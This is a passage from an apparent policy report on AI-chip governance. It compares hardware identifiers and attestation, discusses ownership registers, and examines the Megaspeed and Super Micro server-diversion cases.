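Anyone who extracted a chip's device key could imitate that chip in software, and a remote verifier couldn't tell the imitation from the original. Each GPU has its own key, so one extracted key would compromise only one identity. A verifier that kept records might notice the same identity in two places.

The maker can respond by revoking the certificate. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that an attestation result includes the certificates' status and, where relevant, the reason for a revocation. Prompt revocation matters because the certificates may never expire in practice. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the GPU's certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999. After a revocation, the genuine chip still works but can no longer prove its identity. A register's operators would need another way to identify it, perhaps by inspecting it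 and reading its ECID.

A leak of one of the maker's own signing keys would be much worse. Whoever obtained the key could issue valid certificates for accelerators that did not exist, and every real certificate signed with it would be in doubt. Makers can limit the damage by splitting signing authority. NVIDIA's documentation for switch trays, the units that connect GPUs within a rack, describes a separate signing authority for each manufacturing facility, all under a common root. If one factory's key leaked, devices from the others would remain trustworthy.

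This division does not protect against a maker that is dishonest or under pressure from its government. The maker could keep copies of the device keys or certify fictitious chips, and attestation would still succeed. This may be an acceptable risk for US export control, since the regulator and the maker are under the same jurisdiction. China would have less reason to accept an American company's certificates as evidence that the United States was keeping to a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers such interference a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture could affect an entire production run.

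Outside verifiers also depend on the chipmaker day to day. Intel warns that its own service returns an error if NVIDIA's attestation service is unavailable. Intel can use a local verifier instead, but that verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. A government that wanted to check chips even during a dispute with NVIDIA would have to get its own copies of this information in advance.

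### Identities from manufacturing variation

A key stored in fuses remains on the die when the power is off, so an attacker with a good laboratory can look for it. Semiconductor Engineering describes fuse-based storage as convenient but open to compromise, and reports that designers often choose a physical unclonable function (PUF) instead. A PUF is a circuit that derives an identity from tiny random differences between chips of the same design.

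The most common example uses SRAM, a type of memory found in practically every digital chip. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at either 0 or 1 before any program has written to it. Most cells tend to settle at the same value each time because of small differences between their transistors that the factory cannot control. A block of 256 or 1,024 bytes therefore starts up in a pattern specific to that chip.

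A few cells are so evenly balanced that they start differently each time. The circuit has to correct these errors and then compress the pattern into a stable key. Because the circuit can regenerate the key at every start, the chip doesn't have to store it. An attacker would have to measure the running circuit to steal the key. Copying the chip would require a factory to reproduce random variations it cannot control.

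A PUF changes only where the chip's secret comes from. A verifier still needs proof that a particular pattern belongs to a genuine accelerator, so the maker has to read each chip's pattern once and issue a certificate, as it does for a fused key. PUFs therefore don't protect against a dishonest maker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions them as a possible basis for a chip registry, but adds that their security and feasibility need more research.

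Outsiders might be able to identify a chip by its manufacturing variation without the maker's help. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in its memory timing, measured with ordinary software and no vendor key. This would work on consumer cards, which NVIDIA's attestation does not cover. Before relying on a timing profile, a regulator would need evidence that it stays stable as the chip ages and that an operator cannot imitate it. For now, it seems more useful as a second check than as the identifier in a register.

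### How the identifiers compare

The terms tamper-evident and tamper-resistant apply to each identifier as follows:

| Identifier | Readable without power? | Tamper-evident? | Tamper-resistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on server or board | Yes | Only if it tears on removal | No |
| Laser mark on package | Yes, once the package is exposed | Partly: grinding may show | Slightly |
| ECID in fuses | No | Yes, given production records or a laboratory examination | Yes, if the inspector reads it directly |
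| Serial number reported by software | No | No | No |
| Device key in fuses | No | Partly: altered firmware changes the report, but a stolen key leaves no sign in it | Yes, though not against a well-equipped laboratory |
| PUF | No | Depends on the design | Yes, and the key is absent when the power is off |

Only device keys and physical unclonable functions (PUFs) protect against copying when the verifier is far away. But they are useless to a customs officer inspecting a sealed box of accelerators, because the officer can read little besides the labels.

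### Which accelerators have device keys

NVIDIA introduced this form of attestation with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Intel says its service has been validated with the H100 and the newer B200, and that its client software also supports the H200 and B100. The attestation result includes a unique device identifier for each GPU. NVIDIA's older A100, one of the first accelerators placed under export controls, predates Hopper and is not on Intel's list.

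Until recently the technology worked with only one GPU at a time, a serious limitation because AI companies train models on many thousands. Gu and colleagues could therefore test only a single GPU, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, still called this the central limitation. By June, Intel's documentation described requests that cover up to eight GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 such requests, which a program could easily send. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes attestation for systems with several of NVIDIA's latest-generation GPUs, where the links between GPUs are encrypted too.

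NVIDIA's switch trays also come with an attestation key from the factory. NVIDIA (2026) states that all its external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that help to check firmware, have certificates under an NVIDIA root. The key in such a chip identifies that chip, not the GPU beside it, so a register of accelerators should use the key in the GPU. Otherwise somebody could transfer the registered identity to another board by moving the security chip.

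Intel's documentation covers only NVIDIA's accelerators, so it doesn't show whether those from AMD, Google, Amazon or Chinese makers have comparable keys. CNAS wrote in 2024 that chips from leading firms, including AMD and Intel, already had many of the features that hardware-based checks would need. It added that Google remotely verifies that the chips in its own data centres have not been compromised. An outsider might not be able to do the same. A regulator wanting to require device keys would first have to ask each maker which products have them and whether the maker would let others verify the certificates.

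### Attacks on attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the secure modes of Intel and AMD server processors. These modes matter for GPUs because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a secure CPU to manage the GPU. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the attack requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. In their summary, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain that they extracted keys from the CPU and could then pass off another computer's GPU attestation as their own.

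The researchers did not extract a GPU's device key, so their attack would not let anyone fake an accelerator that does not exist. But it broke the link between the GPU that signs a response and the server that presents it. A regulator could still trust the signature to confirm that a certain H100 still existed, but not to establish what a server was running or which GPUs were inside it.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand attacks that require physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a different physical attack. SecurityWeek's article includes no reply from NVIDIA. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update cannot fix the underlying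 weakness in current CPUs.

The makers' position is reasonable for customers who rent servers in a reputable data centre. These customers want protection from hackers and curious administrators, and they can rely on the data centre to control physical access. In chip tracking, however, the owner of the building may be the person with a reason to cheat. Chuang and colleagues found a similar problem in blockchain networks that accept computers from anyone who can present a valid attestation. They report that some of these networks have started to accept only servers in known, physically secure locations, or only CPUs on an approved list.

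Physical access isn't always necessary. In 2026, researchers presented another CPU attack, called Fabricked, on AMD's server processors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a malicious cloud host could use it to forge attestation reports through software alone, with a 100% success rate. A register that relied on attestation would need a rule for such cases, for example suspending results from affected systems until their operators had installed a fix.

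Gu and colleagues looked for weaknesses in NVIDIA's design and found that some information about the commands passing between the CPU and the GPU remained unencrypted, and that an attacker might be able to reorder or repeat commands. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA. These weaknesses concern the privacy and integrity of computations, and none exposed the device key. The researchers did not test whether a laboratory could extract the key by opening the chip, which they consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not design against such attacks.

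### Whether chips need new marks

A register of NVIDIA's current data-centre accelerators could start with existing identifiers. Inspectors can read the serial numbers printed on the boards, and the device keys in the GPUs allow remote checks. The register would still need a reliable record of which numbers belong together. Intel's sample result includes a 48-digit device identifier for each GPU but not the serial number on the board. An official who read a label in a warehouse would need a table from NVIDIA to match it to a later attestation. NVIDIA or its contractors could compile that table during final testing, when they have both numbers, and add the ECID. Requiring makers to supply such records would probably achieve more than requiring another number.

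Older accelerators are harder to register because nobody can fuse a key into a finished chip. An A100 would have to enter the register under its printed serial number, preferably with its ECID if NVIDIA explained how to read it. At the most sensitive sites, inspectors could also attach their own tags. Other makers' products would have to be handled the same way until the makers documented their keys.

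Existing keys are weakest against an owner who has time, money and physical access to the chip. CNAS warns that makers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand such an attacker, and would have to strengthen them considerably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews one proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which would enclose a security processor in a casing that detects intrusion and erases the secrets inside. The chip could then no longer attest, so the next check would reveal the tampering. FlexHEG's designers expect that a high standard of physical security could take several years to achieve.

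How urgent this is depends on the purpose of the register. A smuggler who moves a few thousand H100s wants to resell working hardware, so he has little reason to risk destroying chips to extract their keys. He can more easily let the chips go missing and ignore requests for attestation. Existing device keys seem adequate for detecting that, if somebody regularly requests attestations and follows up when none arrives. A treaty between rival states would need stronger hardware, and probably inspectors who could open a sample of chips.

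## Registers of chip owners

A device key can identify an H100 but not its owner, so ownership has to be recorded separately. Researchers have proposed several registers for this since 2023. In most of them, the manufacturer enters each new chip and later owners report any transfer. The proposals differ on who would keep the register, which chips it would cover and how much owners would have to report.

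### Who would keep the register

Later proposals draw on 2023 works by Yonadav Shavit and by Fist and Grunewald. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the idea as a ledger to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every chip transfer. Auditors could use it to detect diversion and decide who was liable. Shavit also suggested checking that chips were still with their last reported user. He was interested in how companies train AI models too. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of their computations for a regulator to examine. The regulator would first need to know who has large numbers of chips.

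*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes an international register but does not specify who would run it. An Anthropic employee, writing in Asterisk in a personal capacity, considered a government agency the most plausible choice. An international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also run the register.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined a national register of chip owners in a report written before the 2024 US election. BIS, the US export control agency, would collect registrations from manufacturers and reports of later transfers. Registration by manufacturers would be easy to enforce, because NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Reporting of transfers abroad would be harder to enforce. The United States already makes American firms report transfers of military goods, but Convergence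 Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them.

Convergence Analysis proposes expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that did not report could then lose access to American chips. Convergence Analysis expects allies to object to this as American overreach and surveillance. It also warns that BIS is short of money, and that the president cannot normally give it more without Congress. The Chip Security Act would let the US government keep a record of exported chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* lists the Act among the measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

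A register kept by BIS would suit export control, but China would be unlikely to accept it as evidence about American companies' chips. One proposal would therefore give the register to an international non-profit body. The treaty papers discussed earlier also propose international systems, with either a central database or owners registering their own chips. A compromise could follow the model of nuclear inspection, in which states keep their own records of nuclear material and share the data with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which audits compliance. Rival governments might accept this arrangement for chips more readily than a foreign body holding the only copy of the register.

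| Proposal | Keeper | Chips covered | Events reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Left open | New, cutting-edge chips for AI supercomputers | Transfers by producers, sellers and resellers |
| Asterisk | Probably a government agency | Chips used to train the most advanced models, such as the A100 and H100 | Changes of owner, damage, retirement |
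| Convergence Analysis | BIS | High-end AI chips | Manufacture and transfers |
| Non-profit register | International non-profit body | Chips that could play a significant part in training a high-risk model | Manufacture, sale, rental, destruction, loss and theft |

Convergence Analysis predicts that a global register would probably reduce smuggling immediately. That seems optimistic, because a smuggler who can set up a shell company in days can also register chips in its name. The effect would therefore depend on who checks the entries.

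### Which chips and which events

Some gaming cards are about as powerful as data-centre accelerators, although they exchange data with other chips more slowly. The non-profit proposal gives arguments for and against registering such borderline chips. The register's keeper could easily remove a chip later but would struggle to trace one it had never listed. However, leaving these chips out would burden companies less and could win the register more support. If a low-risk buyer, such as a person with one gaming computer, bought a chip, the retailer would file a final entry with the order number and tracking would stop. Tracking would resume if a large operator later bought the chip.

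Under the same proposal, the parties would report a sale within about seven days. The buyer would have to confirm it, because otherwise a seller could invent a sale to explain a missing chip. A signature made with the chip's device key would be better evidence that the buyer has the chip. But resellers would have to unpack and power up every chip to get its signature, which is unrealistic for a warehouse full of sealed servers.

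Owners also need a reason to keep their entries current. The non-profit proposal suggests a deposit of perhaps 5% of the chip's price, which the manufacturer would pay and later owners would get back in five yearly instalments. An essay in Asterisk put the price of an A100 or H100 at $10,000 to $40,000 in 2023. The deposit on a $40,000 chip would be $2,000, repaid at $400 a year. That is too little to deter a smuggler, but an honest company with 10,000 such chips would be owed $4 million a year and would probably make sure its entries were right. An unclaimed instalment would also prompt the register's keeper to ask where the chip was, much as the FAA learns of scrapped aircraft through renewals.

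### Five kinds of owner

If a form has a single box marked "owner", honest people will fill it in differently. A register should distinguish:

- the legal owner, who has title to the chip and can sell it
- the owner of record, whose name is in the register
- the holder, who has physical possession of the chip
- the end user, who operates it
- the controlling parent, a company that can direct the legal owner or the end user, usually because it holds most of the shares.

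The controlling parent matters because US licence rules can depend on where a company has its headquarters. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, which relays a CBS News investigation, gives the example of RiCloud AI, an NVIDIA customer in California whose owner, Yuxing InfoTech, has its headquarters in Shenzhen. A register that listed only RiCloud AI and its American address would be accurate but would omit the Chinese parent, which is what an export official would most want to know about.

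The other company, Airvres, used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. It changed its name after the US government blacklisted firms related to the parent in March 2023. An official who searched a register for "Inspur" would not find the renamed company. Registers should therefore identify companies by their official registration numbers and record their former names.

### One chip from factory to warranty claim

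Suppose a plant in Taiwan produces an accelerator, and a manufacturer builds it into a server. A finance vehicle, a company set up to own and lease out equipment, buys the server with borrowed money and leases it to a cloud firm in Singapore, which rents the computing power to another company. After a year, the chip fails and the manufacturer replaces it under warranty.

| Step | Legal owner | Holder | End user | What the register should show |
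|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant packages and tests the chip | Chip designer | Packaging plant | None | A new entry with the chip's identifier, model, plant, date and test result |
| The manufacturer builds the server | Server manufacturer | Server manufacturer | None | The new owner, and the serial numbers of the board and server |
| The finance vehicle buys the server | Finance vehicle | Server manufacturer, until delivery | None yet | The new owner, its controlling parent and any lender with a claim on the server |
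| The Singapore firm leases it | Finance vehicle | Cloud firm | Cloud firm | The same owner, plus the cloud firm, its controlling parent, its declared address and the lease dates |
| The third company rents computing power | Finance vehicle | Cloud firm | Cloud firm | The renter and the rental dates, if the rental is large enough to report |
| The failed chip goes back | Server manufacturer | Repair centre | None | An open entry, "returned, awaiting repair or scrapping" |
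| The replacement arrives | Finance vehicle | Cloud firm | Cloud firm | A separate entry with the new chip's own identifier and a link to the old one |

A register of sales would fail to capture leases. The finance vehicle still owns a leased chip, so nobody would have to report anything, and an official with a question would have to write to a company that may have no engineers or data centre. Cloud firms also rent out chips by the hour, and a report for each customer would create too many entries. The non-profit proposal would allow lighter records for low-risk rentals, with enough detail for a later investigation.

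A register can easily lose track of chips that are replaced during repair. If a clerk replaces the old serial number with the new one, the register will list one chip although two exist. The repair centre may fix the returned chip, and somebody may then sell it. The old entry should therefore stay open until the manufacturer returns the chip to service or an independent party certifies its destruction. An operator's own statement that it destroyed a chip on site should not be enough, since a smuggler would make the same claim.

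### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was a known buyer of chips, but there are disputes about who controlled the company and where its chips went.

According to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, HeadTopics' repost of a CNN report, Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. It took its current name in March 2023 and within three years became one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added it and six linked companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for any item under US export controls. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that officials will review applications with a presumption of denial.

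The department cited the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users. The listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime, as Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out. Megaspeed denies illegal transfers. According to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, the company says inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by NVIDIA found no violations. The US criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

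NVIDIA said that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Thairath. Fakti.bg names a company called Swiftdata as its owner. But Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, reports that corporate records connect it to past Chinese state investment. The Chinese technology company Alibaba was a Megaspeed customer. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, also lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business in 2024, and that the business pledged all its assets as collateral. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the US government was wrong to blacklist it.

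These statements could all be true at once. A company can have no Chinese shareholders today and still have a Chinese origin, a Chinese lender and Chinese customers, and NDTV Profit notes that serving Chinese clients is not in itself illegal. A register that recorded only the owner would have shown only Swiftdata. If it had also recorded controlling parents, secured lenders and large renters, officials would have known in 2024 what to ask. They would still have had to read the loan agreement to judge whether the lender had any say over the business.

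The dispute over where Megaspeed's chips went is partly about how many are in its data centres. Crypto News Navigator, a weak source that relays customs data from others, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. A Bloomberg investigation summarised in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* found that Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than NVIDIA saw at Megaspeed's data centres. NVIDIA replied that it had inspected the sites several times and that all the chips were there. Thairath adds that Bloomberg had no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

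A gap like this can have innocent causes, such as chips in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that nobody visited. Settling the matter would require the serial numbers of the imported chips and of those in the data centres. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could resolve the question only if the lawyers also obtained a complete list of deliveries from the sellers, because counting the GPUs on site would not reveal which ones had left.

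US investigators asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. Bloomberg nevertheless found $787m of imports after the cut-off, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. NVIDIA sells most of its data-centre GPUs through intermediaries, so its list did not necessarily stop other firms from delivering chips they already held. A register that required both parties to confirm each transfer could have alerted officials within days, provided that the sellers reported truthfully.

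In November 2026, Bloomberg used a serial number to identify the maker of an NVL72 rack in a Shanghai data centre. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Chinese company had offered the rack as collateral for a loan, and the filing gave the number. Reporters entered it in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it or when, citing company policy.

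The data centre has ties to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to it. With a register, investigators could have looked up the first buyer and every later owner who had reported a purchase, and then questioned the last owner listed. They could not have done this for 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site, which another company disclosed in filings that gave no serial numbers.

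### Checking the register against production

Megaspeed's imports can be compared with its data centres, and a whole register can be compared with the factory's output in much the same way. Suppose a foundry has made 1,000,000 chips of one model. Owners have registered 930,000 of them, and the keeper has proof that 20,000 were scrapped:

1,000,000 − 930,000 − 20,000 = 50,000

The register's keeper cannot account for 50,000 chips, or 5% of production. Heim and colleagues estimate that this could be enough to train an advanced system. But the chips may not have been smuggled. If the manufacturer ships 20,000 a week and buyers have seven days to report, about 20,000 may not have been reported yet. Others could be spare parts in a warehouse, or chips recorded with typing errors.

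The keeper should therefore compare individual identifiers as well as totals. The comparison produces a list of 50,000 missing identifiers, and the manufacturer's shipping records show who received each chip. If 45,000 of them went to the same distributor, an investigator can start there. Comparing identifiers also reveals invented entries. If 10,000 of the 930,000 registered identifiers belonged to no real chip, the totals would still differ by 50,000, but 60,000 chips would be missing.

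The production figure has to come from a source other than the company that registers the chips. A designer that made 1 million chips and wanted to hide 50,000 could report making only 950,000, and that figure would match the register. The foundry has its own records because it processes the wafers and bills the designer for them. An auditor can compare the two companies' figures, so the designer could hide chips only if the foundry agreed to falsify its records to match.

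Even the foundry's total needs checking, because some dies fail their tests and working chips could be falsely recorded among them. If a foundry processed 20,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and 1,000,000 of those 1,200,000 dies worked, its yield would be 83%. Falsely recording 50,000 of the working chips as failures would lower the reported yield to 79%, which an outsider could easily mistake for an ordinary production problem. Auditors would therefore need proof that the plant destroyed the rejects, as well as the test result for each die, which its electronic chip ID makes possible.

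Memory suppliers' sales records offer a further check. Each H100 needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 50,000 hidden H100s would need 250,000 stacks, and the records would show that somebody had bought them.

Chips that never enter the register are called "ghost chips", after "ghost guns", which are home-made and have no serial number. A newcomer would need an advanced factory to make them, so the more realistic worry is that an existing foundry under-reports its output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers this unlikely, but suggests that inspectors could put monitoring instruments on the production equipment or look for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials. Both measures would require the foundry's government to cooperate.

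### Chips already sold and chips made elsewhere

A register that starts with new production would miss every accelerator sold before it opened. Manufacturers could supply much of the missing history from their shipping and warranty records, and Bloomberg's search for the Shanghai rack shows that a serial number can be traced to a manufacturer and model even without a register. Governments could also require large data centres to declare the chips they have, and large operators to register any unregistered chips they buy. Chips already in smugglers' hands would probably remain missing, but the register's keeper could at least list their serial numbers and watch for them in resales and warranty claims.

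Old stock will become a smaller share of all computing power as companies install faster chips. That is only partly reassuring, because better algorithms could let a cluster of old H100s do things in a few years that it can't do now.

Chips from outside the scheme are a harder problem, and how hard depends on the register's purpose. The United States does not need to register Huawei's chips if it only wants to know whether its own exports reach China. It does need to if it wants to verify a treaty that limits training, because a hidden cluster of Chinese chips would break the limit just as one of American chips would. A 2023 essay in Asterisk argued that the United States could set up such a system almost alone, since American companies designed nearly all the chips that mattered. That argument gets weaker as China makes more good chips for itself.

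Chinese operators still seem to want American hardware. The Straits Times reports that the planned ratio of processing power to energy at the Shanghai data centre would be extremely difficult to achieve with Huawei's chips. But a burdensome register could push buyers elsewhere, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists this decoupling as a risk of controlling hardware. Without records from Chinese foundries, other governments would have to estimate China's stock of chips from indirect evidence. Satellite images can locate big data centres, but most of these contain general-purpose computers, and a government could hide one underground.

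### Secrecy and privacy

Competitors could work out a company's plans from a list of how many chips it bought and when, and foreign spies would want the same list. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns of the same risks in reports of computing use, and adds that even an employee who moved from the regulator to a competitor could take valuable knowledge along. Ownership records contain less detail than those reports, but they would still reveal where each country's largest clusters are.

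The non-profit proposal nevertheless favours a public register by default. Open records would make it harder to hide dangerous clusters and allow more people to study them. The proposal notes that the IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. The comparison is weak because chips can be stolen far more easily than reactors, and publishing the address of thousands of accelerators would attract thieves. The proposal also sets out narrower options, in which each government could see only its own country's chips, all treaty members could see everything, or approved researchers could apply for access.

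The register could also limit what each kind of user can look up. A prospective buyer could enter a serial number and learn whether the seller is the owner of record and whether anyone has reported the chip stolen. Investigators could see the full history, and the public could see national totals. This would keep the identities of Gigabyte's customers private from journalists but not from the authorities. However, outsiders would find fewer mistakes in the register, as may happen with the US aircraft register now that private owners can hide their details.

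Individuals have a stronger claim to privacy than companies do, and most proposals would exempt them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests requiring registration only for certain chips or quantities, and points out that governments already require reports of some transactions, such as cash payments above $10,000 to American businesses. Buyers could avoid a threshold by splitting their purchases, so the keeper of the register would have to add up what companies with the same controlling parent buy. The paper also raises the question of how a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse the records. A quantity threshold would keep private citizens out of the records, but not a newspaper or a university with its own cluster.

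### Old hardware in distributed training

All of these registers are based on the assumption that dangerous training needs many advanced chips. A developer might instead connect older or unregistered machines over the internet. A 2023 essay in Asterisk estimated that 10,000 new laptops would need a month to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The laptops would cost $24 million, while training the model in a data centre had cost perhaps $4 million to $12 million at first and less than $1 million by 2023. Volunteers with 600,000 laptops could supply the same amount of computation in one night, but slow connections made either approach infeasible at the time.

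The essay concluded that nobody could train a state-of-the-art model this way, and that anyone who tried would have to coordinate so many people, or buy so much old equipment, that ordinary intelligence work would probably detect it. The claim about feasibility needs rechecking as methods for training over slow connections improve. The claim about detection is more convincing for a scheme with 600,000 volunteers than for a company that quietly links ten sites with 2,000 old accelerators each.

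This affects when a register should stop tracking a chip. The non-profit proposal would relax or end tracking of older models as they become obsolete for advanced work. Age alone is a poor test if old chips can work together across several sites. A safer rule would stop tracking a chip only when its owner, together with its controlling parent and sister companies, had too few chips to matter, and would resume tracking if someone began to collect them.

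## What a serial number cannot show

A register can track a chip only while the number in its records leads to the right piece of hardware. That link can break in four ways:

- The number leaves the item, for example because someone peels off the label.
- Someone copies the number onto another item.
- The records do not contain the number, or they stop before the current owner.
- The number and the records are correct, but the item is somewhere else.

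US prosecutors describe several of these failures in one case, which concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro.

### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing three men of conspiring to divert servers with NVIDIA GPUs to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the company that made the servers. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors do not name the manufacturer, which is not a defendant, but Super Micro has acknowledged its links to the three men, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026).

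The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, describes the alleged scheme as follows:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from the manufacturer as if for their own use.
2. The defendants and the executives prepared false documents showing Company-1 as the end user, so that the manufacturer would approve the orders.
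3. The manufacturer sent the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1.
4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The only specific amount that prosecutors say went to China is at least $510 million worth, between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted. Prosecutors have not published a number of servers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official speaks of "hundreds", which seems low if most of the $2.5 billion in hardware went to China.

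The size of the orders made the manufacturer's compliance staff suspicious. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, they put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

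The auditors still expected to see servers. Prosecutors say the defendants therefore staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the manufacturer's products, and used some of them for an audit in August 2025, when the real servers had already gone to China. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away from the site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun sent him photos and videos of the dummies.

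In December 2025, the US Commerce Department came to check the servers itself. Prosecutors say that before the visit, Sun and another broker took dummies out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and then packed the dummies into the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. The Justice Department did not say in its announcements whether the dummies fooled the inspector.

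### What the stickers were worth

It is not entirely clear where the stickers came from. Tom's Hardware writes that the men moved them from genuine servers to dummies, while Fortune (2026) describes shipping labels peeled off packages. The U.S. Attorney's Office says only that the men removed and attached stickers on the boxes and the dummies.

If the stickers came from real servers, every number in the warehouse would have matched the manufacturer's sales records, and the servers in China would have had no numbers on the outside. If they were copies, two machines could have had the same number. In either case, an inspector with a list of serial numbers could have ticked off every dummy.

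Warm air softens the glue on many ordinary stickers, so they come off in one piece. Labels that tear would have made this harder, but they would not have made it harder to print new ones. Plugging in a few servers would have been a better check, since the dummies did not work.

An ownership register might not have helped either. The proposals require both the seller and the buyer to confirm each transfer. According to the indictment, the conspirators included people on both sides, so they could have confirmed every sale from the manufacturer to Company-1. Those entries might even have been true, because Company-1 did buy the servers. Prosecutors say it concealed what it did with them next.

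A register could still have made the December inspection more productive. With the serial number of every server Company-1 had bought, the inspector could have picked some at random and asked to see them running. The company would have had to explain why none of them switched on.

### What Sun admitted and what remains alleged

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. He admitted four counts, three of them for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States and defraud the country, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The fourth concerned obstruction of justice and was not among the charges that prosecutors announced in March. The court filing became public the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun is due to be sentenced on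 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. He resigned from all his positions at Super Micro the day after his arrest. Chang had not appeared in court by October, and The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes him as a fugitive.

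Sun's plea therefore establishes his own guilt on four counts. The conspiracy to smuggle the servers is no longer just an allegation, because one of its members has admitted it in court. But the plea does not confirm every detail in the indictment, and it does not prove that Liaw directed the scheme or that Chang found a friendly auditor. Super Micro's directors commissioned a review, which ended in August. The company calls the review independent and says it found that current senior managers did not know about the alleged scheme.

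### Labels that leave the hardware

In the Super Micro case, the dummies carried labels taken or copied from other hardware. In a Texas case, real hardware carried false labels.

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) is a sworn statement by an agent of BIS, the US export control agency. It describes an alleged network that bought NVIDIA A100, H100 and H200 GPUs in the United States through front companies. The complaint is against Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia IT company with a parent company in Beijing. The details below are the agent's allegations, not court findings.

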